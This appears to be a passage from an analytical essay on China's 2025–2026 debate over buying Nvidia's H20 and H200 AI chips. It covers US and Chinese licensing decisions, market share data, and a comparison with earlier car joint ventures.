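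That same day the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CNBC that the idea behind the decision was to sell the Chinese enough for their developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Until then, Chinese critics had had to infer what the seller wanted. The former minister He Guangyuan had also used the image of addiction when he compared the car joint ventures to opium. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, likewise described the administration's aim as keeping China "hooked" in its analysis *Back to the Future*, and judged that this did not fit with Beijing's push for self-reliance.

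Hao read the reversal as a response to Chinese firms' release of chips that performed nearly as well as the H20. On this reading, American companies would have lost the market if the ban had continued, and China would have moved faster towards independence. Lifting the ban would slow the spread of Chinese chips. Brookings' commentary *How Overly Aggressive Bans on AI Chip Exports to China Can Backfire* shares much of this analysis but uses it to support the opposite goal. It argues that denying China American chips would push it to develop its own, which would weaken America's lead.

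Chinese opponents of buying American chips warned both that America would stop selling them and that it would keep selling them. A halt hurts the companies that had planned to use the chips, but it also sends their orders to Chinese chipmakers. It does the most damage after years of purchases, when software is hard to move to other chips and the Chinese alternatives have had little chance to improve. The halt of April 2025 came early enough that it probably helped Chinese chipmakers more than it hurt them, though not the companies whose orders went unfilled.

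In public, the Chinese government did not treat the H20 as a trap. In a statement quoted in the newsletter Geopolitechs's *To Buy or Not to Buy?* (2025), the commerce ministry urged Washington to keep removing restrictions and complained about US measures against Huawei's Ascend chips. But at the end of July the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that might let outsiders monitor the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied there were any. Unlike the economic objection, this one would hold even if imports did Chinese chipmakers no harm.

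### The argument over the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China, but only under licence to approved customers and with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. A White House official said the government would collect its share as an import tax when the chips entered the United States from Taiwan for a security review on their way to China. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but on large AI models it performed more than six times as well as the H20, according to Xinzhi Observatory, a technology outlet that belongs to the nationalist news site Guancha.

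Hu Xijin, one of China's best-known commentators, called the approval a 阳谋, a scheme carried out in plain sight. He thought Washington wanted to keep Chinese companies on American chips and weaken China's drive to develop its own. He could still accept limited purchases, provided every order sped up China's own technological progress, but he did not explain how to measure that. Xiang Ligang, who comments on the telecom industry, was more dismissive and predicted that China would let in very few of the chips. He argued that America could approve sales one day and ban them the next, and that the chips might contain backdoors. He also said China did not need them, because there had been no shortage after it stopped buying the H20 and some computing centres were partly idle.

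The people who ran the computing centres described a shortage instead. A representative of one Chinese cloud company told the business magazine Caixin that the best Chinese chips had only reached the level of the H20, and that cloud companies had been willing to pay extra even for that. Another said that Chinese chips could handle some inference, but that the country was short of computing power for training large models. The *People's Daily* interview that warned about CUDA also conceded that the Nvidia chip then open to Chinese buyers was too weak to train models with a trillion parameters. Xiang may be right about the idle centres, since chips that cannot train a large model do not relieve a shortage of training power. The cloud companies are better witnesses to the shortage itself, although they also had a commercial interest in buying chips.

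Xinzhi Observatory claims that the largest model developers had been training on full-strength Nvidia chips for some time by renting them from cloud providers, while 99 percent of Chinese AI companies had to make do with the H20 or Chinese products. ChinaTalk advises readers to treat the outlet's assertions with caution. If this claim is correct, legal sales of the H200 would have mattered most to smaller companies.

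The H200's other practical attraction was that Chinese developers could put it to work almost at once, because they had written most of their models for Hopper, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H20 and H200. An analyst told the Tencent Technology writer Su Yang that even Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would force developers to redo their operators and tools. That is probably too strong, because Blackwell also uses CUDA, and Wu Xiaobo Channel says that moving within CUDA takes almost no work. Either way, a buyer in a hurry would choose the H200. But the choice was easy only because these companies had already spent years on Nvidia's platform, so the best commercial reason for buying the chip also supported the warnings about lock-in.

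Supporters of buying did not think imports would end the effort to build Chinese chips. DeepTech, the Chinese media brand of *MIT Technology Review*, argued that two years of reversals in Washington had taught companies not to rely on American supply, and that a few approved chips would not change this. Xinzhi Observatory wanted China to train models on the H200 for the time being and use the gains to help its own chip firms. A buyer who expects another ban has reason to keep a Chinese supplier in business. But a company that uses a weaker chip bears all the disadvantages itself, while it shares the benefits of a better Chinese industry with everyone, including its competitors. Companies left to themselves would therefore probably buy fewer Chinese chips than the government wanted.

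Officials seem to have seen the problem. Geopolitechs reported that the state planning agency and the industry ministry had called in Alibaba and other companies to ask how many H200s they wanted. Beijing was considering treating purchases as a stopgap and tying each company's quota to the number of Chinese chips it bought and used. Such a quota would let the imports in while guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers some sales and experience. The foreign ministry said only that China favoured cooperation that benefited both sides.

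The first cloud representative rejected the idea of lock-in. "Back then, all computers were imported," he told Caixin. "Eventually everything became domestically produced." He has a point that imports don't always prevent a domestic industry from developing, since Chinese companies went on to make computers in enormous numbers. But "everything" is an overstatement, because for decades most of those computers ran Microsoft's Windows on processors that American companies had designed. In his 2016 speech, Xi had cited the alliance between Microsoft and Intel as an example of the strength that China's leading companies lacked.

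## The H200 decisions of 2026 and how far the comparison with cars holds

At the start of 2026 Washington was ready to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, but Beijing had not decided whether to let the chip in. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, far more than Nvidia had available. In January Chinese customs told agents that the chip could not enter the country.

### Approvals without deliveries

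Beijing softened its position late that month, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting. It approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent*. Officials were still working out the conditions attached to the approvals, and one source said the terms were too restrictive for the companies to place orders. It is not clear that Beijing ever adopted the quota it had been considering, which would have required companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200 order.

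Some of the delay came from the American side. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reported that in early February Washington was willing to license sales to ByteDance, but Nvidia had not accepted the terms, which included customer checks meant to keep the chips away from China's military. By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In mid-July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

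Also in July, The Information described a narrower Chinese plan, which AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) summarises. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference. The total might be fewer than 200,000. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each company's US licence apparently allowed it to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

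### November 2026

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries. On the unofficial market a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier.

On November 17 Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, gave investors the first solid sales figure. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but had since stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company's forecast for the next quarter,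 reprinted in Hartware's *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for Third Quarter Fiscal 2027* (2026), assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. The forecast alone would mean little, because Nvidia had assumed the same for the quarter in which it sold the $2.4 billion.

The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong. If it had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000. A year earlier, an eight-chip server cost about 2 million yuan, or roughly $37,000 per chip including the rest of the server, so $2.4 billion probably bought between 65,000 and 100,000 chips. If Kessler was right in July, not much of the stockpile could have arrived before the quarter began. Nvidia or an intermediary outside China may still have owned most of the chips, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. Nvidia's figure is the better guide to sales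 because the company reported it to investors, while the stockpile figure comes from two anonymous people.

In the same week, the United States also moved to restrict Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's computing power abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said its new rule, which took effect on November 19, would stop companies from getting around the export limits through data centres in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s, which is small for training a large model. Data centres already above it had 90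 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

Beijing's import limits had given Chinese companies a reason to do their computing abroad, and Washington was now restricting that too. Both policies pushed them towards Chinese chips. It is too early to tell how strictly Washington will apply the rule, but the politics did not favour leniency. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" to China.

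### What Chinese chips could do

The market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of them (55 percent) and Huawei about 812,000 (20 percent). All Chinese suppliers together had 41 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reported that in the first half of 2026 Nvidia's share fell to 34 percent (678,000 cards) and Huawei's rose to 28 percent (572,000). Huang has said that Nvidia held about 95 percent before the export controls, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

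These are shares of cards, so a weak card counts as much as a strong one. IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34 percent or whether the figure included the banned B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) ("Nvidia's Share of China's Data-Centre AI Chip Market Falls to 34%, Shipments Down 44%"). Licensed H200s can have made up only a small part of that share, because so few had arrived by July.

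The market also appears not to have grown in units. Nvidia's 678,000 cards were 34 percent of the total, which implies about 2 million cards for the half-year, the same as the average half-year in 2025. Huawei shipped nearly twice as many cards as in the first half of 2025, but only slightly more than in the second half. Nvidia's shipments fell by about a third from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Much of the recent change in shares therefore came from Nvidia's decline. This fits the earlier warnings that Chinese factories could not expand quickly, although each newer card may also do more work.

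In January Huawei's chips could match the H20 but were far behind the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. In the spring Huawei launched the Atlas 350, with a claimed performance nearly three times the H20's, Tom's Hardware reported. That would be about half the H200's performance. Chinese chips could run finished models, but companies still preferred Nvidia's for training the largest ones. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Chinese suppliers had passed half the market without displacing Nvidia in training the largest models.

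Buyers also still wanted Nvidia's products. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that meets the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These orders might not lead to deliveries, as had happened with the H200, but they were for more cards than Nvidia had shipped in China in all of 2025.

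### The two bargains compared

China expected Volkswagen to pass on know-how, whereas Nvidia offered its Chinese customers only a finished product, without the design or a production line. Strictly speaking, nobody proposed to trade market access for technology in 2026. The most common complaint about the car policy, that foreign companies promised technology and held back the important part, therefore cannot apply to the H200.

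China had less to learn from buying H200s than from making cars with foreign companies. Suppliers and engineers learned by making cars and parts, but an H200 arrives complete. The people who learn from it are those who train models on it, and most of them do not work for chipmakers. Knowledge can still move with staff who leave Nvidia. Zhang Jianzhong, who founded the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, used to run Nvidia's business in China, much as Yin Tongyao came to Chery from a Volkswagen venture. But this kind of learning depends on Nvidia employing people in China, and buying more H200s would add little to it.

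The H200 buyers have different incentives from the Chinese car partners. SAIC earned money on every Volkswagen its venture sold, so a good car of its own could reduce its income. Alibaba pays for every H200, and it saves money if the chips from its own designer, T-Head, become good enough to use instead. T-Head had 7 percent of China's AI chip shipments in the first half of 2026. The search company Baidu also owns a chip designer, Kunlunxin. Switching away from Nvidia is expensive, but these buyers have no profit from Nvidia to protect. This is probably the largest weakness in the comparison, because profit from the joint ventures was central to the explanation of why the car partners did not try harder to develop their own cars.

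Protection also worked differently for cars and chips. Tariffs and import bans kept rival cars out while Shanghai Volkswagen went on selling a German design. The 2026 limits kept out the foreign chips themselves and left more room for Chinese-designed ones. Moore Threads' revenue rose 147 percent in the first half of the year, to 1.736 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Protection can make Chinese firms complacent too. Many of the local computing centres built in 2025 had implicit orders to "buy Chinese", and they may care as little about the quality of the chips as government offices once cared about the price of a Santana. Competition among Chinese suppliers should limit this complacency. IDC tracks eleven of them, and nine increased their shipments in the first half of 2026.

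The proposed quota would have worked much like a local-content rule. Under both, a company gets easier access to a foreign product by buying a certain amount from Chinese suppliers. But the local-content rule put Chinese parts inside a German design, while the quota would have put whole chips designed in China alongside American ones.

A rule requiring companies to buy Chinese chips in proportion to their H200s could still reward them for buying chips they never use. If the ratio were one to one, a company that wanted 10,000 H200s could comply most cheaply by buying 10,000 of the weakest Chinese cards and leaving them in a storeroom. The chipmaker would get the money but no reports of faults from engineers using the cards. To prevent this, officials would have to track use as well as purchases, which is harder.

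Relying on foreign suppliers is riskier for chips than it was for cars. Peugeot left Guangzhou because of its losses, not because the French government ordered it to, whereas Nvidia's sales depended on licences that Washington granted, delayed and rewrote. A Chinese carmaker that wanted its own model could hire a German design company, but a Chinese chipmaker cannot simply buy what it lacks, because the American controls also cover advanced chipmaking equipment. The risk also depends on whether the customer owns the chips or rents computing power. If exports stop, an H200 in a Chinese data centre keeps working, while a customer who rents computing power in Malaysia can lose it if the provider fails to get a licence. In 2026, though, Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 imports, so that year's events are weaker evidence of the risk of an American cut-off than the H20 halt of 2025.

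Chips also age much faster than the Santana did. Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin, two generations after Hopper, in the same quarter that H200s first reached Chinese buyers in any number. No company is likely to build its business on one imported chip for two decades. But Chinese designers also have to keep up with this pace. If one of them matched the H200 in 2027, Nvidia would already have replaced that chip twice.

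### Models

The comparison with cars works less well for AI models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies already design their own, while the car partners lacked the ability to develop a new product. The AI companies publish many of their models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A Chinese business that loses access to an American model can switch to one of these, and nobody can take back a copy it has already downloaded.

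The situation would be different if Chinese businesses built everything on closed American models, which they could reach only over the internet. Some did so before OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, but the Chinese alternatives have improved since.

Chinese developers therefore depend on foreigners mainly for the computing power to train the next model. Officials told DeepSeek, among other companies, that it could apply for H200s. American policy has also concentrated on computing power. The November rule that tightened access to chips also removed an export classification for the weights, or trained parameters, of AI models. The Biden administration had introduced that classification in January 2025, and its successor had declined to enforce it. Its removal may not reflect a considered judgement about models, since Washington was scrapping most of a larger regulation at the time.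 Still, a limit on rented chips affects a company like DeepSeek far more than a limit on American model weights would.

### Delay, and imported tools

One objection to using the car story as a guide is that delay does more harm in AI. China's car industry spent twenty years behind foreign firms and still did well when electric cars arrived. A company that trains a model a year late has to sell it against competitors' newer ones, and may not get the customers and revenue it needs to train the next. If 600,000 H200s really were waiting in Hong Kong, a rough calculation suggests that China was giving up at least twice the computing power of everything Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. Each H200 has six times the power of an H20, so together they would equal 3.6 million H20s. Huawei's 572,000 cards, at one to three times the power of an H20 each, equalled 0.6 to 1.7 million.

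Supporters of self-reliance can reply that the delay affects training far more than the daily use of AI, which Chinese chips can increasingly handle, and that Beijing did let some H200s in for training. They can also argue that a delay China chooses is easier to plan for than one Washington imposes. These arguments are stronger against unlimited imports than against letting in the chips already waiting. A tripling of server prices suggests that buyers were not finding good substitutes. The harm from the delay may also take time to show, because companies trained the models they released in 2026 partly on chips they had bought earlier.

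The other objection is that an H200 is a tool that developers use to make products they design and own, whereas a Santana was a product sold to taxi companies. By this reasoning, the H200 should be compared with the imported machinery in a car factory, and few people would say that China should have refused German presses until it could build its own. China's model developers are good evidence for this view, because they became strong while Nvidia supplied most of the market, and the skills they gained are their own.

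Critics answer that these skills accumulate in the wrong industry. A company that trains a model on an H200 learns about models and Nvidia's software, but this does nothing for the factories that struggle to make enough usable Chinese chips. Chinese chipmakers grew most once Nvidia's supply was shrinking, although the AI boom and government orders were also helping them. The plan that The Information described in July has a related weakness. It would guarantee Chinese chips a lot of inference work and leave training to Nvidia. Chinese chipmakers would then get better at the work they can already do but get little practice at the work they cannot, much as the Santana's suppliers became good at making parts.
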